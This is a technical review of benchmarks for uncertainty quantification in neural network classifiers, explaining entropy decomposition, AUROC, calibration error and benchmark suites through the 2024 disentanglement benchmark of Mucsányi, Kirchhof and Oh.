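# Benchmarks for uncertainty quantification in neural networks: tasks, aggregation of scores and tests of disentanglement

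## Uncertainty scores and how they are graded

Uncertainty quantification is the study of how much to trust a machine learning model's individual predictions. The usual setting is classification, where a neural network takes an input such as a photograph and returns a probability for each possible class. An uncertainty quantification method also gives each input an uncertainty score, a single number that is higher where the model should be trusted less. A hospital could pass the high-scoring scans to a radiologist, and a company short of training data could pay people to label the high-scoring photographs first. Dozens of methods produce such scores, and a benchmark compares them using data, tasks and metrics fixed in advance.

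Early methods aimed to give one score for the total uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes how the field has since come to aim for several scores per input, each tied to one source of uncertainty. Such scores are hard to grade, and the first difficulty is with the probabilities.

### Why a classifier's probabilities are not enough

The network's own output can serve as an uncertainty score. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, the score is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which takes almost no extra computation. But this score can be misleading for inputs unlike the training data. A classifier turns its raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum, and this step does not measure how far an input lies from the training set. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*,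 sketch a two-class problem in which a point far outside the training data gets class 1 with probability 1, because the fitted function extrapolates to a large value there. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, produced the same failure by rotating an image of a handwritten 1 step by step and feeding it to LeNet, a small digit classifier. LeNet classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, and gave these wrong answers quite high probabilities.

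The probabilities can also be inaccurate on familiar inputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of their day were overconfident. For example, the average confidence of a 110-layer network (the probability of its chosen class) was well above its accuracy. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer classifiers are instead underconfident on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with confidence below accuracy.

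A probability alone does not show why an outcome is uncertain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would answer 50/50 in both cases, but they could look up the word, while no amount of study would settle the toss. The toss is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more training data. The word is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and could be removed by more data or a better model. Predictive uncertainty is the total from both sources. The source may not matter if a model has to answer immediately, but it matters when other actions are possible, because paying for more labels would help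 with the word but not with the coin.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one measured feature, so more data on that feature cannot separate them. Adding another feature may separate them, which would make the supposedly aleatoric uncertainty reducible. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the split a modelling convention that depends on the chosen models and features. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects reducibility as the criterion and describes observations whose net value to the learner is strictly negative. The usual definitions still work for benchmarks if "aleatoric" is understood as relative to the available inputs.

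### From one prediction to many

A single probability vector cannot express the difference between the coin and the word, but a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors, can. For the coin, all the weight is on (0.5, 0.5); for the word, half is on (1, 0) and half on (0, 1). Both distributions average to (0.5, 0.5) and differ only in their spread. An ordinary network does not produce a second-order distribution, and the main families of methods differ in how they obtain one.

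A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, each trained from its own random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks. Each network returns a probability vector, and the set of vectors serves as the second-order distribution.

Gal and Ghahramani proposed using dropout at test time, which needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Their method leaves it on at prediction and runs the same input through the network many times, and each pass gives a slightly different vector.

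A Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a trained network. The Gaussian is centred on the trained values and is narrow in directions where a small change would sharply raise the training loss. Each set of weights drawn from it gives one probability vector. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that one can add the procedure to a downloaded pretrained network.

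An evidential network needs a single pass. It outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and these amounts determine a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. In the ten-class example of Sensoy and colleagues, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give that class an average probability of 41/50, or 0.82. If there is no evidence for any class, the distribution is uniform over all probability vectors.

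Some methods don't use a second-order distribution. Mucsányi and colleagues include several that return a score directly, such as the distance between the network's internal representation of an input and its representations of the training data, or the output of a small extra network that predicts the main network's loss. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package with its own benchmark, also covers credal sets, which are sets of candidate probability vectors without weights.

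Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish the method that produces the predictions from the measure that summarises them. Almost any method can be combined with any measure, because a formula for a set of probability vectors applies whether the vectors come from an ensemble or from dropout. An aggregator is a formula that turns a second-order distribution into one uncertainty score. A benchmark therefore tests a method and its aggregator together, and either may be the cause of a poor result.

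### Splitting the entropy

The standard aggregators rest on entropy, which measures how spread out a probability vector is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and for two classes it peaks at ln 2 = 0.693 nats, at 50/50. A decomposition formula splits predictive uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The most widely used is the entropy decomposition that Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out alongside a version based on variance. For an ensemble of M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and mean prediction p̄, it reads

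$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

In words: the entropy of the mean prediction equals the mean entropy of the members plus the mutual information. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if one knew which member to believe. In practice one computes the two entropies and subtracts. Two inputs with two ensemble members each show the split at work, in nats:

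| Input | Members' predictions | Mean prediction | Predictive | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| B | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |

On input A each member has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 of the 0.693 total comes from differences between the members' predictions. On input B the members all predict that the two classes are almost equally likely, so the whole 0.673 counts as aleatoric. The totals differ by only 0.02, so a user who saw only the totals would treat the two inputs alike.

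The formula is an identity, so it holds even if its terms don't measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named after. The epistemic term measures disagreement among ensemble members, so it is 0 when all of them have learned the same mistake. This would happen on input B if the true probabilities were (0.1, 0.9).

Mutual information, the epistemic term, also isn't highest under complete ignorance. An evidential network with no evidence is a natural way to represent that state. For two classes, its uniform distribution gives a predictive entropy of 0.693, with an aleatoric part of 0.5 and an epistemic part of 0.193, about half of input A's epistemic part. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among several known objections to mutual information and adopts a variance formula instead.

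### The tasks and their metrics

A benchmark has to compare uncertainty scores with something observable. In correctness prediction, that is whether the classifier got each test input right, and a good score is higher on the wrong predictions. The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positives are the wrong predictions. Suppose two wrong predictions have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong prediction has the higher score in three of the four wrong–right pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it.

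Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, uses the same metric, but here the positives are the unlike inputs. For example, a benchmark might mix three ordinary photographs with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two corrupted ones with scores of 0.5 and 0.7. The corrupted photograph has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one corrupted and one ordinary photograph, so the AUROC is 0.83. This result doesn't depend on whether the classifier labels any of the photographs correctly.

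In selective prediction, the model may abstain on its most uncertain inputs, and the benchmark grades it on the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. The four predictions from the correctness example, ordered from least to most uncertain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. Accuracy is 1 at a coverage of one quarter, then 1/2, then 2/3, and 1/2 when the model answers everything. The average of these four values, 0.67, approximates the area under the accuracy–coverage curve. Many papers instead plot risk, here the error rate, and report the area under the risk–coverage curve. This area is about 0.33 in the example, and lower is better.

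These areas depend on the quality of the classifier as well as the quality of the scores. A classifier that gets 5 of 10 inputs wrong and gives those five the highest scores has a perfect AUROC of 1 and an average accuracy of 0.82 over the ten coverage levels. A classifier that makes only one error, but gives it the fifth-lowest score, has an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than chance, and a higher average accuracy of 0.92. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that detecting errors and reducing errors are different goals. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the classifier's influence by rescaling the risk–coverage area so that 0 stands for the best possible ordering of the same predictions and 1 for a random one. The four-prediction example has an area of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the best ordering and 0.50 for a random one, so its rescaled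 area is 0.43.

Calibration concerns the size of the probabilities and not their order. Guo and colleagues explain it with 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n test predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

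$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 60 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are right, while another 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 26 of them (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't rank right predictions above wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right on 70% of inputs and assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every one has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

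In tests by Hekler and colleagues, the recent classifier ConvNeXt was more accurate on ImageNet than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides the raw outputs by one constant fitted on held-out data, cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. The improvement did not hold when the data changed. On the two most severe levels of image corruption, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 0.018 and 0.034.

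Benchmarks grade aleatoric uncertainty scores against human disagreement. When many annotators label the same image, the shares of labels they give form its annotator distribution, and the entropy of that distribution measures how ambiguous they found the image. The metric is Spearman's rank correlation between the model's scores and these entropies, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly the two order the images. For example, if ten annotators split 10–0, 9–1, 7–3 and 5–5 on four images, the entropies are 0, 0.325, 0.611 and 0.693. If the model's scores rank the images in the same order but with the middle two swapped, the rank correlation is 0.8. Mucsányi and colleagues note that on real data even an ideal score may have a correlation below 1, because the human entropies contain ties.

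Active learning tests an uncertainty score by using it to choose which inputs to label. Experimenters train a model on a small labelled set, label the unlabelled inputs with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat. The metric is the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of labels, which is in effect the average accuracy over the rounds. If selecting by the score gives accuracies of 60%, 70% and 75%, the average is 68.3%. Random selection that gives 55%, 62% and 75% averages 64%, although both methods reach 75% in the last round.

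The entropy decomposition also has its clearest justification in active learning. Depeweg and colleagues show that the mutual information equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the network's weights from learning one more label. They tested the decomposition on an artificial curve, 7 sin x plus noise that varies in strength with x, using 750 training points with few in two stretches of the curve. The epistemic part was high in those stretches, but the total failed to pick them out. After 150 rounds of active learning, selection by the epistemic part gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79, against −1.92 for selection by the total. On another artificial problem, where the epistemic part and the total behave alike, selection by the epistemic part had almost no advantage (−2.04 against −2.06).

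### Labels in place of uncertainties

None of these tasks compares a score with the true uncertainty, because datasets do not contain it. A typical image dataset records one label per photograph. The label "cat" is compatible with a true probability of 0.99 or 0.6, so it cannot show which of two models predicting those values is closer to the truth. Epistemic uncertainty is even harder to get from the data, since it depends on the model and its training set as well as on the image. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted in 2016 that the "ground truth" is usually unavailable, and they graded their ensembles on calibration and on behaviour with unfamiliar data instead. Every benchmark since has had to choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task used in place of a quantity that nobody can observe.

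OOD detection is the most common proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues argue that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance. Paplhám and colleagues object that the best possible OOD score is instead the ratio of an input's density under the unfamiliar data to its density under the familiar data, and neither density depends on the labels or the classifier's errors. A classifier may correctly label a strange-looking cat, and OOD detection would then penalize a score that tracked only the classifier's errors, because that score would be low. Paplhám and colleagues propose using regret, the expected loss of a predictor minus that of the best possible predictor at the same input. Computing it requires the true label distribution or a good substitute.

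Annotator distributions are the usual substitute, but they also have limits. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled set of 10,000 small photographs, has about fifty labels per image, which is many by the field's standards. Yet if 2% of people would label an image differently from the rest, fifty independent annotators would still all agree on it 36% of the time. Annotators can also disagree because they rushed or misread a class name, in which case the disagreement reflects how the labels were collected more than what the image shows. Researchers who generate their own data, as Depeweg and colleagues did with their sine curve, avoid both problems and know the true noise at every point, but their data are far simpler than photographs.

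## Benchmark suites from 2019 to 2023

The first large suites tested whether a classifier's confidence stays accurate when the data change. Later suites added methods, much larger networks and new tasks, and their rankings increasingly differed.

### Calibration on corrupted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted versions of the test set. For photographs they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the labels remained valid and they could still measure accuracy and calibration. Ideally, confidence would fall in step with accuracy. They ran similar tests on newsgroup posts and on an advertising dataset of 37 million examples, in which they replaced some categorical values at random. Inputs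 from completely unfamiliar datasets have no correct label, so for those they mostly compared the confidence of the predictions.

They compared seven methods: the plain softmax probabilities, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks, stochastic variational inference (which learns a mean and a spread for each weight), and versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they affect only the last layer. They reported the ECE and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual label. A prediction of (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the first class is correct and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it is not. The table gives medians over the corrupted versions of each dataset, and lower is better throughout.

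| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ad clicks | Brier score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.667 |

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that ensembles did best on most metrics. The ImageNet results clearly support this, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble. The ensemble did better there under heavier damage, with an upper-quartile ECE of 0.110, against 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. One metric is not enough to compare methods, because on ImageNet dropout had a much lower ECE than plain softmax but a worse Brier score.

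Doubling the number of filters in single networks did not improve calibration under medium or heavy corruption, which suggests that ensembles do not succeed just because they have more weights. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. The ranking of methods on handwritten digits was a poor guide to larger problems. Variational inference did best on shifted images of digits, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet and did very badly on the ad clicks, with an ECE of 0.254.

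Ovadia and colleagues also warned that temperature scaling loses much of its benefit as the data change, and the 2025 tests by Hekler and colleagues on newer classifiers support this.

### More methods and larger models

Comparing methods across papers was still difficult because each paper had its own code and way of tuning. In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) published 83 ready-made implementations covering 19 methods and nine tasks, with at least five metrics per task. Coverage was uneven, with twelve methods listed for ImageNet but only three for sorting users' text requests by intent. The paper's contribution was this shared code, and it contains no ranking of the methods. Its main chart shows the accuracy and calibration error of eight methods on ImageNet, but the researchers deliberately left out the legend and referred readers to online leaderboards.

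Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, built on that code and asked whether one large pretrained model could do well on many tasks without being adjusted for each. Their suite covers ten types of task across 40 image and text datasets, including calibration, selective prediction, active learning and OOD detection with unseen classes. Their Plex models extend a pretrained transformer with an efficient ensemble, whose members share most of their weights, and a modified last layer. They trained models with up to a billion parameters, pretraining on up to four billion images.

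In one of Tran and colleagues' OOD tests, which required models to distinguish ImageNet photographs from pictures of places, model size mattered more than Plex's additions. The AUROC rose from 0.773 for the smallest Plex model to 0.831 for the largest, but a model of the largest size without the additions already reached 0.828. Across models, the OOD results correlated at 0.99 with performance on the pretraining data. Tran and colleagues suggest that predicting well may matter more for this task than estimating uncertainty well. If so, a method can rank higher in an OOD test only because it was applied to a better network.

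In the Plex experiments, adding members to an ensemble consistently helped, but a single network of the next size up used about as much compute as four smaller ones and tended to do better. However, on retina scans, which look very different from web photographs, the largest Plex model was less accurate (90.0%) than an earlier ensemble of smaller networks trained from scratch (91.6%).

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) evaluated 523 existing ImageNet classifiers, using the probability of the chosen class as the confidence score. The best, a vision transformer, had an AUROC of 0.885 for predicting whether its classifications were correct. The largest Plex model had 0.877, despite having more parameters and far more pretraining data. In selective prediction, one vision transformer was 99% accurate on the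 47% of images it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL had high overall accuracy but could not reach 95% at any coverage. Among the training techniques compared, distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved the scores most.

Temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC as well as the calibration. Dividing every raw output by the same constant can change the order of the confidence scores, and hence the AUROC, when there are three or more classes. Suppose one image has probabilities of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another has (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), so the first has the higher confidence. Dividing the raw outputs by 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives confidences of 0.51 and 0.63. The second image now ranks higher because it has no close runner-up. Galil and colleagues found that the models whose AUROC improved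 tended to have a fitted constant below 1, as in this example.

Galil and colleagues also reported that dropout at test time made correctness prediction worse. They ranked predictions on ordinary ImageNet images, whereas Ovadia and colleagues, who reported good results for dropout in 2019, looked mainly at calibration on corrupted data, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. The decline may also come partly from the aggregator, because Galil and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged prediction with dropout but the highest probability without it. In a companion study, they found that dropout did well at detecting unseen classes.

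Over all 523 models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was close to zero, and within families of similar design it could be strongly positive or strongly negative. These results do not support the link that Guo and colleagues had found, in a smaller sample, between larger, more accurate networks and worse calibration.

### Different tasks, different winners

Ensembles and dropout need several passes through a network, which is too slow for some uses. Single-pass methods instead estimate uncertainty from where an input falls in the network's internal representation. DDU, for example, estimates how densely the training data fill each region of that space and treats inputs in sparse regions as uncertain. Such methods had done well at OOD detection. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) asked whether these methods' uncertainty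 scores could also separate correct from incorrect predictions as images became more corrupted.

Most of them could not do so reliably. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.866 for dropout, 0.850 for an ensemble, 0.782 for the entropy of a plain softmax prediction and 0.673 for DDU. SNGP, which computes its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities, was the best single-pass method at 0.833. The next test used a driving simulator, where the network had to label every pixel of a street scene as the sun set or the rain grew heavier. There DDU fell to 0.467, worse than chance. The paper states that SNGP consistently beat the softmax entropy, but in the simulator SNGP scored 0.853 and the softmax entropy 0.854.

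These results show that a good OOD detector can predict errors poorly, but not that DDU measures epistemic uncertainty badly. Classifiers often misclassify familiar but ambiguous images. A purely epistemic score should be low on these images, which would hurt its results on correctness prediction.

Papers on OOD detection used different datasets, and some tuned their detectors on the test images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) standardized the datasets, removed overlapping images and set aside separate data for tuning. They evaluated about 40 methods and divided the OOD datasets into near and far groups. The table shows these groups and the AUROC of the simplest detector, which uses the highest softmax probability.

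| Familiar data | Near sets | Far sets | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 0.760 | 0.852 |

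The meaning of "near" varies between rows. For the two CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues grouped unfamiliar datasets by content. The near sets show objects, as CIFAR does, and the far sets show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so the researchers grouped its unfamiliar datasets by how difficult they were to detect. The far sets are therefore easier by construction for ImageNet, but not necessarily for CIFAR. On CIFAR-100, the simplest detector did worse on the far sets than on the near ones.

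No method scored best on every dataset. On the near sets for CIFAR-10, KNN, which measures the distance to the closest training examples, outscored ASH, which modifies the network's internal activations, by 0.906 to 0.753. On the near sets for the full ImageNet, ASH outscored KNN by 0.782 to 0.711.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, in which corrupted or restyled images of familiar classes count as familiar. A blurred image of a dog should then get a low OOD score. In the 2019 test, its uncertainty should rise if blurring makes the classifier less accurate, so the two tests place conflicting demands on a single score.

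In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) tested whether uncertainty scores can rank unfamiliar inputs among themselves, whereas OOD detection only requires these inputs to score higher than familiar ones. They trained eleven methods on ImageNet and tested them, without further training, on photographs of bird species, car models and products for sale. The network has no output for these classes, so the benchmark uses its internal representation to find the most similar other image for each image, then checks whether the two have the same class. A good uncertainty score is higher when the classes differ, and the metric is again an AUROC.

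The best method reached 0.569, not far above chance, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on the new classes reached 0.68. A small extra module that predicts the network's own loss came second, at 0.568. Performance on ImageNet was almost unrelated to performance on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.09. A simpler check on ImageNet, how often a model gave a cropped image a higher uncertainty than the original, had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the new results. Ensembles transferred poorly, but Kirchhof and colleagues had let the members share everything except their output layers to save computation. The result is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks.

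On five further datasets with several human labels per image, models that scored higher on the URL metric also tended to give uncertainty estimates closer to human uncertainty (rank correlation 0.80). Kirchhof and colleagues therefore describe their benchmark as mainly a test of aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty to OOD benchmarks.

### One score at a time

Most of these suites gave each method one score and evaluated one kind of uncertainty at a time. One partial exception, *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021), tested eight algorithms with six uncertainty measures on ImageNet-scale data. Ensembles and MIMO, which trains several subnetworks inside one network, performed best. The metrics measured performance on known and unseen classes, but not how well the methods separated two sources of uncertainty.

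Plex came closer to testing disentanglement, because it included a test of label uncertainty alongside OOD detection. Tran and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with annotator distributions on CIFAR-10H and on ReaL-H, a new version of ImageNet. However, nobody relabelled the ReaL-H images for which several models had agreed with the original label, and the researchers treated those labels as unanimous. More importantly, they used the same predicted probabilities for label uncertainty and for their main OOD tests, so they had no separate epistemic score to check for a reaction to ambiguous labels.

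OOD detection alone cannot show whether an epistemic score also responds to label ambiguity. Suppose a score is 0.1 and 0.2 on two familiar photographs and 0.6 and 0.7 on two unfamiliar ones. A second score is identical except that it is 0.5 on the second familiar photograph, because that photograph's label is ambiguous. Both scores rank the unfamiliar photographs highest, so both have an AUROC of 1. But someone using the second score to decide which photographs to label would see a high value on the ambiguous one, where more labels would not remove the uncertainty.

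Three of the four researchers who created URL addressed this problem in the 2024 benchmark. Mucsányi and colleagues found that no existing method gave a pair of scores that separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. They also found that performance was levelling off on tasks of total uncertainty, which much of the earlier work had measured, while tasks tied to a single source of uncertainty remained harder.

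## The 2024 benchmark of Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh: methods, tasks and results

The Plex experiments had shown that a better network can be mistaken for a better uncertainty method. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore reimplemented nineteen methods on one network per dataset and tested them all on the same tasks.

### Nineteen methods on two datasets

For ImageNet, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, and trained it for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data) with each method. The plain network was 78.5% accurate. For CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet 28-10 from scratch, usually for 200 epochs. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported the mean, lowest and highest results. The experiments took about 1.5 years of computing time on consumer graphics cards. One method, DUQ, was unstable and ran out of memory on ImageNet, so the ImageNet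 results cover eighteen methods.

Twelve of the methods are distributional: they produce a second-order distribution. The other seven are deterministic and return a score directly. The table shows where each method's score comes from and how long the method took per batch of ImageNet images.

| Method | Type | Source of the uncertainty score | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Distributional | Five separately trained networks | 0.48 |
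| Shallow ensemble | Distributional | One network with several output layers | 0.07 |
| Dropout | Distributional | Repeated passes with random units switched off | 2.12 |
| SWAG | Distributional | Gaussian fitted to weights saved during extra training | 2.87 |
| Laplace | Distributional | Gaussian around the trained weights of the last layer | 0.39 |
| GP | Distributional | Last layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions | 0.08 |
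| SNGP | Distributional | As GP, with constraints on earlier layers that help preserve distances between inputs | 0.09 |
| HET | Distributional | Learned noise on the raw outputs | 0.05 |
| HET-XL | Distributional | Learned noise on the representation before the last layer | 0.06 |
| HetClassNN | Distributional | Dropout combined with learned noise on the raw outputs | 2.29 |
| EDL | Distributional | Evidence for each class, as in the network of Sensoy and colleagues | 0.08 |
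| PostNet | Distributional | Evidence computed from the density of each class's training data | 0.08 |
| Baseline | Deterministic | Probabilities of the plain network | 0.06 |
| Temperature scaling | Deterministic | Rescaled probabilities of the plain network | 0.08 |
| Loss prediction | Deterministic | Extra output that predicts the network's loss | 0.06 |
| Correctness prediction | Deterministic | Extra output that predicts whether the answer is right | 0.06 |
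| DUQ | Deterministic | Distance to the nearest class centre | not run |
| DDU | Deterministic | Density of the training data around the input | 2.39 |
| Mahalanobis | Deterministic | Distance to the nearest class in several layers | 1.54 |

Small differences in these times depend on the state of the computing cluster, but large ones matter in practice. Dropout took about 35 times as long as the plain network.

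For each task, the researchers evaluated the distributional methods with whichever of up to fourteen aggregators worked best, while most deterministic methods had only their one standard score.

Each of the thirteen tasks is a metric. Seven concern correctness prediction, selective prediction and calibration, and four compare the model with human labels. One is accuracy, which does not measure uncertainty. The last, the AUROC for OOD detection, is the only one that concerns epistemic uncertainty.

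### The Mahalanobis detector

Several of the benchmark's conclusions depend on the Mahalanobis method, which works on an already trained network. For each of several layers, it computes the average representation of every class in the training data, along with one covariance matrix that describes how the representations vary around these averages. For a new image x, it then measures the distance to the nearest class:

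$$d_\ell(x) = \min_c \,\bigl(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\,\bigl(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\bigr)$$

Here f is the representation of the image in layer ℓ, μ is the average representation for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance makes differences increase the distance more in directions where the training images vary little. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the nearest class average by 2 units on only the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 units on only the second, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

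The method also changes each image very slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, because this widens the gap between familiar and OOD images. A logistic regression then sets the weight of each layer. Fitting the regression requires both kinds of images, so the researchers used an equal mix.

The Mahalanobis detector was the only method in the benchmark to use OOD examples before testing. These were ImageNet photographs with corruptions of severity two on a five-level scale, the same severity as in the main OOD test.

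### Two records of human disagreement

The benchmark uses the entropy of the annotator distribution as its reference for aleatoric uncertainty, and its two datasets were labelled in quite different ways. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*) showed online workers one small photograph at a time and asked them to click one of ten labels as quickly and accurately as possible. The 2,571 workers made 511,400 choices, or about 51 per image. Every twentieth trial was an obvious image, and the researchers excluded 14 workers who got too many of these wrong. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree more, so the disagreement is partly about what is visible at that resolution.

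Asking people to choose among ImageNet's thousand labels would have been impractical, so Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used six image models to propose candidate labels. If all the models agreed with an image's original label, the researchers kept that label without showing the image to raters. This left 24,889 of the 50,000 images. Five raters viewed each of these with up to eight candidate labels at a time and answered whether each labelled object was present. They were told to answer yes or no only if they were 95% sure, and maybe otherwise.

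Beyer and colleagues turned these answers into ImageNet-ReaL, which gives each image a set of valid labels. A benchmark of aleatoric uncertainty requires probabilities, so Tran and colleagues averaged the raw answers into the label distributions of ReaL-H, treating unrated images as unanimous. Mucsányi and colleagues follow this approach and compute the entropy of each distribution.

The entropy of the human labels for an ImageNet image can be high even if the raters agree. If all five confirm that a photograph shows both a desk and a monitor, each label gets half of the votes and the entropy is 0.693, the same as if the raters were evenly split between the two. This high entropy is partly justified, because the original dataset records only one label for such a photograph and it could have been either. But the choice of label was not random. Beyer and colleagues estimated that a model picking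 at random among the valid labels would match the original label on 29.9% of the "desktop computer" images. A strong classifier matched it on 71.1%, apparently by learning patterns in how the labels were chosen. A classifier that is rightly confident about the recorded label can therefore get a low score on an image with high human entropy.

The zeros in the ImageNet reference are also questionable. About half of the images have an entropy of 0 because several models agreed on them, and a ResNet-50 is likely to be confident on the same images. Some of the measured correlation with "human" uncertainty may therefore reflect agreement between models. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images and found more than one valid class in 33.3% of them, compared with 14.9% in ImageNet-ReaL. Their annotators marked every object that stood out,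 and early in the project even tiny ones, so many of the extra labels do not indicate real ambiguity. Still, some of the images with an entropy of 0 probably show several classes.

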